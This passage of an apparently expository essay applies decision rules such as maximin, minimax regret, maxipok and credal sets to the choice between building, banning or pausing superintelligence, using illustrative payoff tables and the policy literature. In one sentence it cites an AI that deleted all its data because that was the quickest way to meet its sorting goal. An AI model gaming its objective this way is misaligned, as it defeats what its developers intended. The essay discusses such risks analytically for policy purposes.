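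Halt's lead over Prohibit also depends on averaging. Its payoff of 50 is an average of 60, 90 and 0, and averaging requires probabilities, which maximin is not supposed to use. If we list the three outcomes as separate states, Halt scores 0 in two states, once because of a breach and once because researchers approve a system they wrongly believe to be aligned. Prohibit still scores 0 in only one state, so it now ranks first under either repair. This makes sense, since someone who cares only about worst cases should be wary of any plan that lets people approve a superintelligence later.

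Prohibit's 30 involves a similar gamble, because a secret project might skimp on alignment and kill everyone. If the 30 stands for an even chance of 60 or 0, and we list those outcomes as separate states, Prohibit and Build each score 0 in two states. Leximin then compares their third-worst payoffs, 60 for Prohibit and 100 for Build, and ranks Build higher. If we also list two different ways for alignment to fail while a ban holds, Build scores 0 in three states and Prohibit ranks higher again, although nothing about the world has changed.

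The economist Eric Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, says that one condition captures complete ignorance better than any other: dividing a state into several substates should not affect the choice. Maximin meets this condition. Leximin breaks ties that maximin leaves, but it violates the condition because its choices depend on how finely the states are divided.

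Treating every state as equally likely has the same weakness. With the original four states, Build has the highest average payoff (50, against 46 for Halt and 38 for Prohibit). If we count two ways for alignment to fail instead of one, Build's average falls to 33 and Halt has the highest average, at 39.

### When the ban has the worse worst case

Suppose enforcing a ban could produce a lasting tyranny, which someone rates at −20, worse than extinction. Prohibit's worst payoff is now −20 while Build's is still 0, so maximin ranks Build above Prohibit. If a halt could lead to the same tyranny, maximin picks Build. If only the open-ended ban carries this danger, Halt and Build tie at 0, and leximin breaks the tie in favor of Halt.

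A rating of −1 would have the same effect, because only the order of the worst cases matters. Someone who would rather live under a tyranny than see humanity go extinct should rate the tyranny above 0, which restores the three-way tie. Build also loses its advantage if a misaligned superintelligence could impose something at least as bad as the tyranny. The rule favours prevention only if its worst case is milder than those of the other options.

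Supporters of a ban think the fear of tyranny is overblown. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a ban with nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. It argues that a ban adopted today would not need to be very invasive, because cutting-edge AI requires so many specialised chips and so much electricity. That is a decent argument that tyranny is unlikely, but maximin ignores likelihood. The argument helps only if it makes tyranny so far-fetched that the chooser can leave it out of the possible outcomes. Another page on the site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, calls for monitoring and strict enforcement, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger completely.

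Bostrom would replace maximin with maxipok, his rule of thumb of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule can distinguish between options that might all end in extinction. Suppose that a lasting ban counts as OK and that a breach ends well whenever alignment would have worked. Prohibit then comes first for any p and h between 0 and 1, because humanity survives if either alignment or the ban works. Halt comes second because of the chance of mistaken approval, and Build comes last.

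However, Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, and one of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. If a permanent ban on superintelligence counts as such a catastrophe, Prohibit ranks last, because it leads to an OK outcome only if someone successfully breaks the ban. Halt then ranks first, as long as it is unlikely to become permanent. So the ranking under maxipok, too, depends heavily on how bad a lasting ban would be.

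### The case for maximin in AI policy

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a new technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. He considers AI a prime example and thinks regulating it now is better than waiting. The newsletter *AI Snake Oil* argues that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. Tokson replies that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds.

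Tokson is right that missing probabilities don't justify doing nothing, but it is less clear that his argument supports maximin. His example of a step in the right direction is SB 1047, a Californian bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Such a law might make extinction less likely, but extinction would be the worst case with or without it, so maximin gives no reason to pass it.

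Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the chances of three steps: superhuman AI, misalignment and extinction. For superhuman AI, they can look at the machines that already beat people at chess and Go. For misalignment, they can look at cases such as an AI that developers trained to sort data quickly, which deleted all the data because that was the quickest way. For extinction, they can look at what invasive species have done to native ones, or at humans, who have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

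If these estimates are good enough to calculate expected values, it would be strange to ignore them. If they are too rough for that, they may still show that extinction is a credible threat, which is enough for a maximin argument.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) is much less enthusiastic in *Maximin*, calling the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds it attractive in four circumstances. The first is when the worst case is very bad and fairly likely, and the second is when it is very unlikely but bad enough to matter even after multiplying by its probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the worst case in both circumstances. Scher and colleagues' claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable fits with these two because it relies on a probability. The third is when the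 probability distribution has "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.

Sunstein's remaining circumstance is Knightian uncertainty, where maximin can be used to make a choice but expected value can't. Even then, he is cautious about removing a danger if doing so would cost a great deal or give up very large gains. New technology might also bring "miracles", which he describes as a mirror image of worst-case scenarios.

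Other philosophers defend precaution on moral grounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Catriona McKinnon argues in the context of climate change that people should not impose on later generations conditions that they themselves could not accept. Her argument applies only partly to superintelligence. It covers servitude under a misaligned system and a tyranny that grew out of a ban, because later generations would live under those conditions, but it does not cover extinction, which would leave no later generations.

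### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when a worst-case argument is reasonable. In his illustration, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk a bullet for an extra $50. Gardiner drew on John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it sensible only in special circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Gardiner's conditions as follows:

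- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or all estimates are extremely insecure.
- The choosers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The choice about superintelligence nearly meets the condition about probabilities, since neither p nor h has a firm basis. But few people are completely ignorant about them. Someone who is confident that p lies between 0.8 and 0.95 knows a good deal, and would have to ignore it to use maximin. A rule that works with a range of probabilities would suit that person better.

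Extinction through failed alignment also seems realistic enough to count, given how many leading researchers worry about it. But a standard low enough to include this threat will include others. A breach of the ban is surely realistic too, and a government could plausibly abuse its enforcement powers.

Build has an unacceptable worst case. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone developing an uncontrollable technology that could wipe out humanity. But a ban may not prevent that. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reads Gardiner as requiring the precaution to guarantee that it prevents the catastrophe. A ban meets that requirement only if h is 1.

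The hardest condition to meet is that people care little for gains above the "guaranteed minimum". Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and to eliminate tumours without the side effects of chemotherapy. It could also help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Someone with a year to live would care about such gains, because the minimum they are guaranteed under a ban is an early death.

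Whether the condition holds depends on how much a lasting ban is worth. It holds almost perfectly under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions and fails completely under Bostrom's life expectancies. The illustrative payoff of 60 leaves another 40 points to gain, which seems too much to call little. Halt comes closer to meeting the condition, because it gives up only 10 points if the halt lasts and alignment would have worked.

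The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. He thinks some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this view, a person can value the cures enormously and still refuse to accept any chance of extinction to get them. But every option in the table carries some chance of extinction, so this person would have to look for the option that makes it least likely, and maximin can't identify that option.

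Steel has nearly the opposite worry, that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a ban were certain to hold and worth 99, the expected-value rule would also rank Prohibit above Build for any p below 0.99. Several rules give the same answer in such a case, so it can't help us decide which one to follow when a ban might fail or has large drawbacks. Another paper, *There is no core to precaution*, questions whether any single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

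Gardiner's argument therefore supports Prohibit only for people who think a ban would almost certainly hold and that life without superintelligence would be nearly as good. For everyone else, it gives a reason to take the danger seriously but does not show which option is better.

### Ignoring the odds

Maximin gives the same answer whether p is 0.01 or 0.99, which critics find absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5, depending on the state of the world. Maximin selects the first because its worst payoff is one point higher, and would do so even if the second option had a known 99% chance of yielding 15.

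Economists similarly objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose by maximin. The standard defence is that risk aversion describes how people respond to known odds, whereas maximin is for cases where the odds are unknown. Milton Friedman would have rejected this defence, because he thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. By that reasoning, anyone who prefers Prohibit to Build and puts h at 0.5 implicitly puts p below 0.35.

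But a probability may be a poor guide to action even if someone can be persuaded to state it. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

Elster's point seems right about Norway, but people know a little more about p, because they have some evidence about how present alignment methods work and fail. A more moderate view would give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to modify the arguments for maximin to support such a view, and argues that an aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds.

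### Giving up the gains

Maximin also ignores how good the best outcomes are. If aligned superintelligence were worth 10,000 points instead of 100, leximin would still rank Build last, because Build would still have two payoffs of 0.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that counts both extremes. Under his rule, which Maskin discusses, the chooser picks a degree of optimism α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

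α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff).

When α is 0, this rule is maximin. On the full table, where every worst payoff is 0, Build scores 100α, Halt 90α and Prohibit 60α, so Build ranks first at any level of optimism above 0.

If we leave out the state in which alignment and the ban both fail, Halt scores 45 + 45α and Prohibit scores 30 + 30α, while Build still scores 100α. Build then scores highest only if α is above about 0.82. The choice here depends more on whether we count that state than on whether the chooser is moderately optimistic or moderately pessimistic.

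We can also compare how much an option improves the worst case with how much it worsens the best case. With the same state set aside, choosing Halt instead of Build raises the worst payoff by 45 and lowers the best by 10, which looks like a good trade. Choosing Prohibit instead of Build raises the worst payoff by 30 and lowers the best by 40, and it is much less clear that this trade is worthwhile. These comparisons don't require probabilities, but they do require numerical payoffs, so a ranking of outcomes is no longer enough.

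Applying maximin to every threat would be ruinous. A government facing twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability would have to spend heavily on preventing each one, and might have nothing left for lesser disasters that were 90% likely. Supporters of a ban may be right that superintelligence is an exceptional danger, but to justify singling it out they would probably have to appeal to how likely the catastrophe is or how little it costs to prevent.

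### Precaution against precaution

A strong precautionary principle would require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Sunstein objects that regulation has risks too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. His essay *Precautions & nature* calls the strongest versions incoherent. Applied to superintelligence, the principle would forbid Build because alignment might fail, and Prohibit because a ban might lead to tyranny or drive the work underground.

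According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, replies that this is a caricature. Most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Cases such as asbestos support him, since regulators often waited too long for proof of harm. But restricting the principle to severe dangers does not help much here, because both sides fear a catastrophe.

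Steel agrees that a minimum standard of evidence is not enough, because the precaution's own harms might meet it too. Like the philosopher Neil Manson, he divides a precautionary principle into a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. He adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

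For example, Steel thinks climate change could be catastrophic, but a carbon tax that reduced world output by 1–3.5% by 2050 would not be. The same principle can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

Whether a ban on superintelligence satisfies the principle depends on which harm the principle is meant to prevent. If the harm is extinction, lost cures and tyranny do not count against the ban. The ban fails only if there is good enough evidence that it could itself cause extinction, perhaps by leaving the work to a careless secret project. But Steel calls climate change potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. If superintelligence could prevent most of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a ban might well count as catastrophic by that standard, and the principle would recommend against it.

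Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Manson objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. That gap matters a great deal for superintelligence. If Halt and Prohibit both passed the consistency test, efficiency would presumably favour Halt, because the benefits would still be attainable. But any later decision to build superintelligence would have to pass the same test.

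In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) proves two theorems that, he argues, rule out every version of the precautionary principle for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. The more powerful theorem uses two ideas that many people would accept. One is that an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than its rival to end fatally. The other is that a better chance of a good outcome can make up for a greater chance of a fatal one. These ideas can contradict each other when applied to the same pair of options.

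Boyer-Kassem (2017) replies in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that Peterson assumes people can weigh fatal and non-fatal outcomes on a common scale, which many defenders of precaution deny. Steel adds that it would be arbitrary to say exactly how much extra chance of an excellent outcome would offset a given extra chance of catastrophe.

The philosopher Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction arises if the sufficiently riskier option is acceptable in even one pair of options, without a common scale or an exact offset. In a related result, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* shows that a precautionary principle without some proviso would let even the smallest increase in catastrophic risk outweigh any benefit. Each of the two provisos the paper considers violates another reasonable condition.

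Peterson's theorem does not apply to maximin, because maximin does not compare likelihoods. This does little to help supporters of a ban, whose best argument does compare them: it says that a ban makes extinction less likely. If they turn that argument into a strict rule, they have to hold that no benefit could justify a substantially greater risk of catastrophe.

Stewart considers using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. The chooser first weighs the trade-offs and keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities. The chooser then applies precaution to the options that remain. Suppose that h is 0.5 and any p between 0.1 and 0.6 is reasonable. All three options pass the first step, and leximin picks Halt with the original payoff table. If every reasonable value of p is above 0.43, only Build remains after the first step,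 so the chooser never compares worst cases.

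## Choosing by the largest regret

If alignment and a ban would both fail, every option in the payoff table ends in catastrophe, so the choice makes no difference. Yet this state leaves maximin unable to choose. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in a review of a book by Wald. Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe it in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* as a response to Wald's pessimism in considering only the worst states.

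Savage's rule compares regrets. The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between what the option yields there and what the best available option would have yielded. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols, it picks the option a for which

max over s of [max over d of u(d, s) − u(a, s)]

is lowest, where d runs through the available options and s through the states. The name suggests an emotion, but the economist Charles Manski uses it as a measure of performance. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, explains that an option's largest regret is the most it can fall short of the best choice because the chooser doesn't know the true state. Like maximin, the rule needs no probabilities. But it does need numerical payoffs, because its user has to subtract them.

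### How the rule differs from maximin

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares the two rules in a choice between two medical treatments. Suppose that treatment A cures between 40% and 50% of patients, that treatment B cures between 35% and 90%, and that any combination of rates within those ranges is possible. Maximin picks A because its worst rate is higher. But a doctor who picks A could miss out on as many as 50 percentage points (if A cures 40% and B would have cured 90%), while a doctor who picks B could miss out on 15 at most. Minimax regret therefore picks B. In problems of this form, it always picks the treatment whose range has the higher midpoint.

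The rules also differ in how evidence affects the choice. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that following it could mean acting as if completely ignorant, however many experiments one had run. Manski notes that this happens in randomised trials, where the results don't affect the maximin choice. In common trial designs, following minimax regret comes close to picking whichever treatment did better on average.

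Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study planning for infrastructure such as power grids, where a single disaster scenario can ruin every plan. They argue that it makes little sense to give up large gains in other scenarios for a tiny improvement in that one. One extra point for a doomed ban was enough to make maximin rank Build last, but under minimax regret that point gives Build a regret of only 1, which is too small to matter. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with maximin, a fairly small advantage for minimax regret.

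### The regrets of Build, Prohibit and Halt

| Option | Alignment would work, ban would hold | Alignment would work, ban would fail | Alignment would fail, ban would hold | Alignment would fail, ban would fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Prohibit | 40 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Halt | 10 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 55 |

If Build and Prohibit are the only options, Build's largest regret is 60 and Prohibit's is 70, so the rule picks Build. If Halt is also available, the rule picks Halt.

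Halt's largest regret, 55, comes from the state in which alignment would have worked but someone breaches the halt, so Halt scores 45 instead of 100. If that payoff were below 40, Build would rank first. Halt scores 15 points more than Prohibit in this state because of the alignment research done during the halt, and it stays ahead of Build only if that research adds more than 10 points. Mistaken approval matters much less than under expected value. In the state where a halt would hold and alignment would fail if tried at once, Halt's payoff could drop from 50 almost to 0 and Halt would still rank first.

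The choice between Build and Prohibit alone follows a simple condition. Let v be the payoff of a ban that holds, and let b be the payoff after a breach in a world where alignment would have worked. Build's largest regret is v. Prohibit's is 100 − b, provided that a breach is no better than a lasting ban. Prohibit therefore wins when

v + b > 100.

The table's values add up to 90, so Prohibit would win if either were more than 10 points higher. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, v is 99.7, and Prohibit wins even if a breach leaves almost nothing. With Bostrom's life expectancies, v is about 3 and Build wins easily. Prohibit would also win if failed alignment scored below −10 instead of 0, because Build's largest regret would then exceed 70.

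*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) ranks the two mistakes in the opposite order from the table. It argues that rejecting an alignment scheme that would have worked loses comparatively little, while trusting one that fails loses an astronomical amount. This is plausible if the rejection only delays an aligned superintelligence. If the rejection is permanent, the loss is small only for someone who already values a lasting ban at nearly 100.

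Like maximin, the rule ignores how likely each state is, because neither p nor h appears in the condition. Users can account for likelihood only by deciding which states are plausible enough to list. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, might leave out both states in which alignment would work, and Prohibit would then have no regret.

Listing more states can also change the choice. Prohibit's score of 30 and Halt's score of 45 after a breach are averages over careful and careless builders. Suppose we list the careless builder as a separate state, in which Prohibit and Halt score 0 and Build would have scored 100. Prohibit and Halt now each have a largest regret of 100, and the rule picks Build. This clearly illustrates Anderson and Zachary's warning that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

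### When a rejected option decides the result

Suppose we remove Prohibit from the original table. The best payoff where alignment would fail and a halt would hold falls from 60 to 50, so Build's largest regret also falls to 50. Halt's largest regret is still 55, so the rule now picks Build. A legislature following the rule would switch from halting to building because the sponsors of a permanent ban had withdrawn their bill, even though nothing about halting or building had changed.

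Most decision rules avoid this because they satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that an option nobody chooses should not affect the choice among the others. Minimax regret violates this condition, and in 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called that a very serious objection to the rule. Maximin satisfies the condition, and *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about a version of maximin that uses probabilities, in which adding or removing options never changes the order of the rest.

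Adding an option can also reverse the ranking of Build and Prohibit. Suppose Halt is unavailable, but governments could forbid superintelligence while developing specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery. This option, "narrow AI under a ban", scores 75 if the ban would hold, 30 if alignment would work but the ban would fail, and 0 if both would fail.

| Option | Largest regret without narrow AI | Largest regret with narrow AI |
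|---|---|---|
| Build | 60 | 75 |
| Prohibit | 70 | 70 |
| Narrow AI under a ban | Not available | 70 |

Build now ranks below Prohibit, as it does whenever narrow AI would be worth more than 70 in the state where alignment would fail and the ban would hold. In practice the chooser would take narrow AI, which ties with Prohibit under this rule but does at least as well in every state and better in two.

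A small change produces the case that troubled Chernoff. Suppose a narrow-AI industry would give a secret project better tools, so that the narrow-AI option's payoff after a breach is 25 instead of 30. That option's largest regret rises to 75, which leaves Prohibit with the smallest maximum regret. The presence of the narrow-AI option has then changed the choice from Build to Prohibit, even though the chooser rejects that option.

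Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best in at least one state, adding a suitable new option can make it the overall winner. They worry that firms competing for public contracts could exploit this. AI policy faces the same danger, because the people who list the options usually have a favourite. Judging options against the median option instead of the best one makes such manipulation harder. But Anderson and Zachary also show that, given a few technical conditions, any rule that minimises a function of ordinary regrets can be manipulated this way unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

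Halt is fairly safe from this kind of manipulation. New options that score between 0 and 100 might beat Halt, but they cannot put Build or Prohibit ahead of it. Aligned superintelligence already scores 100 where alignment would work, so a new option can raise the best payoff only where alignment would fail, and that never raises Halt's largest regret above Build's or Prohibit's. However, Halt's lead over Build depends on keeping Prohibit on the list.

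### Should regret depend on what was available?

Manski does not think violating the independence condition is reason enough to reject minimax regret. He asks whether the violation leads people to choose badly, and points out that when the rule returns a single option, no other option dominates it. The economist Amartya Sen likewise argued against judging a decision rule by such conditions without considering the context of the decision.

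The rule also satisfies a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes from the economist Jörg Stoye. Under this condition, adding an option that is never strictly best in any state cannot change the choice, except to the new option itself. Adding Halt therefore cannot reverse the order of Build and Prohibit. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition also rules out the "decoy effect", in which a plainly inferior product makes a similar one look more attractive.

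So only an option that would have been the best choice in some state can affect the result. Defenders can argue that such an option is relevant. Building a superintelligence that kills everyone loses more if a ban could have preserved most of the benefits of AI than if the ban would have been miserable. It seems reasonable for a government to care about this difference.

However, the people who die are no worse off because a better ban was available. Build leads to extinction in that state whether the alternative was worth 50, 60 or 75, and someone who cares only about outcomes has no obvious reason to treat these cases differently. The defence is more convincing for an official who must later justify a decision to an inquiry by explaining what else they could have done, but nobody will hold an inquiry after extinction.

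It is also hard to say which options count as available. A permanent ban that would never pass is legally available but perhaps not practically available, and the choice between Build and Halt depends on which sense we use. Anyone using the rule should at least list the best policy they can think of for each state before calculating regrets.

### Dividing a budget

A government must choose whether to allow superintelligence, but a charitable foundation can divide its money between alignment research and work on bans. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski shows that minimax regret always splits a divisible resource between two options when neither dominates the other.

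Suppose a funder spends a share δ on prevention and the rest on alignment, and that the payoff is the average of Prohibit's and Build's payoffs, weighted by those shares. If alignment would work, every dollar spent on prevention is a mistake, and the regret is at most 70δ. If alignment would fail and a ban would hold, the regret is 60(1 − δ). Raising δ increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of them is smallest when they are equal:

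70δ = 60(1 − δ)

δ = 60/130, or about 46%.

The remaining 70/130, about 54%, goes to alignment. The largest regret is then 70 × 60/130, or about 32, roughly half the largest regret from spending everything on one approach. Manski describes such a split as a way to balance two possible errors.

A funder who maximises expected value instead spends everything on the better option, except in a tie. Under maximin, all divisions of the budget tie, because they all score 0 if both alignment and a ban would fail. If we leave out that state, the maximin division puts about 77% into prevention. If Halt is added as an option, the division that minimises the largest regret puts about 57% into halting, 43% into alignment and nothing into prohibition, but it lowers that regret only from 32.3 to 31.4.

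The 54% is imprecise because it depends entirely on the 70 and the 60, the largest loss from each kind of mistake. Anderson and Zachary show that this is typical, since at most two scenarios determine the answer when the choice is a single proportion and the costs have a suitable shape. If a breach left 50 points instead of 30, the largest loss from choosing prevention would fall from 70 to 50, and prevention's share would rise from 46% to 55%.

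The funder also has to consider the whole budget at once. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects, each of which loses 3 in one scenario and saves 4 in the other. Minimax regret approves either project on its own, because going ahead risks a regret of 3 and refusing risks 4. When the two are considered together, it picks only one, because doing both risks a regret of 6, doing neither risks 8, and doing one risks 4.

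### Half a ban

The calculation assumes proportional returns, so that half the money buys half the result. This is reasonable in Manski's medical version, which assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's, so giving a drug to half the patients produces half of its total benefit. With superintelligence, everybody shares the same outcome, and a ban that covers half the world's laboratories may not prevent anything, because the other half could continue.

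Suppose that prevention achieves nothing until it receives 60% of the budget, and that returns are proportional from there on. A funder who gives it 46% wastes that money. The payoffs are 54 wherever alignment would work and 0 everywhere else, so spending everything on alignment dominates this division. Giving prevention the full 60% would be better, because it lowers the largest regret to 42. If the threshold were above about 86%, prevention would cost too much and the funder should spend everything on alignment.

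The threshold applies to everyone's combined spending, so a small foundation should first find out what others are doing. A modest grant could be extremely valuable if prevention is just short of the threshold, but might achieve nothing if it is far below. The two kinds of work can also help each other, since a ban gives researchers more time. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) points to Manski's earlier work on dividing treatments when they interact or when welfare is not proportional, so dividing the budget may still be right in these cases, though probably not into shares of 54 and 46.

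### Can safety work make failure worse?

Some philosophers suggest that money spent on making AI safe could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but would not save her. Without it she might break a few bones, and with it she might die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

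- AI will sooner or later cause a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety work postpones the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

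It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They consider three kinds of reply.

Cappelen and colleagues dispute the optimists' claim that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous.

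Others would focus on limiting the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as developing antivirals, but they think the same obstacles would defeat attempts to contain a very powerful system. They admit that some measures both make an accident less likely and limit its damage. For example, handles fixed to a rock face make a climber less likely to fall, and she can also grab them to slow her fall.

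A third reply is that more matters than the first failure. The benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster, or people might learn from a serious accident. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning would keep up with AI, but concede that they can't decisively answer someone who thinks one severe accident would make humanity stop developing AI for good.

The argument depends largely on the premise that failure is certain. This premise removes both states in the payoff table in which alignment would work. Prohibit then dominates Build, and the funder has no reason to pay for alignment even if it does no harm. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible implication.

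A weaker claim would still affect a funder who thinks alignment might work. Suppose alignment research makes a failure 40 points worse, which is possible if an AI could do something worse than kill everyone. The largest loss from wrongly choosing alignment then rises from 60 to 100, and alignment's share of the budget falls from 54% to 70/170, about 41%. If the failure is only 10 points worse, alignment's share is 50%. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer alignment work that also limits damage, but a weak reason to end alignment research.

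### A full application to climate policy

Using minimax regret on a real problem takes much more than a four-state table. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the choice of how quickly to cut carbon dioxide emissions.

To define the states, they combined five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two accounts of what cutting emissions would cost and five estimates of the damage from warming, which gave 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 model structures. For each structure, they calculated the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare, which produced 100 candidate policies. They then scored every policy in every structure, giving 10,000 results from which to calculate regrets. They used probabilities for uncertain quantities within each structure,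 but did not need to say how likely each structure was.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret stops net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that maximises average welfare, treating all the structures as equally likely. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the structures. Across all the policies and structures, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

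The cuts are rapid because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Aversion to regret may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches net zero emissions in 2050. Minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, as Anderson and Zachary explain, so this candidate was chosen by the same criterion as the averaging policy. Yet the two reach net zero decades apart, apparently because only the candidate had to come from the list of 100. Part of the gap between the minimax-regret policy and the averaging policy could have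 the same cause.

The method largely avoids Chernoff's objection. Because the list already includes the best emissions path for each structure, adding another path cannot raise the standard for measuring regret. Nobody can yet make such a list for superintelligence, since that would require knowing the best possible policy in each state.

Extreme results need special care because a single one can decide the choice. One of the damage estimates implied that warming could eventually make cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia thousands of times richer than they would otherwise be, so Rennels and colleagues capped the gains at 500% of a country's baseline income. Someone applying the rule to superintelligence would face the same problem with almost every payoff, and would have no comparable models or measurements for setting caps.

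The climate study also leaves out learning. Each policy follows a path set at the start, regardless of later evidence, so none of the 100 candidates resembles Halt.

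## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

The expected-value rule needs exact figures for p, the probability that alignment would work, and h, the probability that a ban or halt would hold, while maximin and minimax regret ignore both. Most people know something about these probabilities, but not enough to give exact figures. Someone might be confident only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and that h lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Several decision rules can use ranges like these directly.

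### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of probability distributions a person considers reasonable, used in place of a single distribution. In this example, each distribution combines one value of p from 0.1 to 0.9 with one value of h from 0.3 to 0.8, and treats alignment and the ban as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold exact opinions and together represent one person's beliefs.

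The main argument for credal sets is that evidence may not single out one probability. If someone's credence that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 is 0.75, it is hard to say why it shouldn't be 0.75001. The encyclopedia also uses two coins to explain the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. The first coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the second. A single credence of 0.5 in heads describes both coins, although far more evidence supports it for the first. A credal set can assign 0.5 to the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the second. Alignment is more like the second coin, except that we can't run repeated trials to learn the odds.

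Supporters of single probabilities reply that the two credences differ in stability, since one more toss would hardly change the credence for the tested coin but could greatly change the credence for the other. That is true, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin. Someone who maximises expected value and gives heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins has no reason to prefer either.

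The philosopher Isaac Levi, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, thought that refusing to give a single probability could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any exact figure would be arbitrary.

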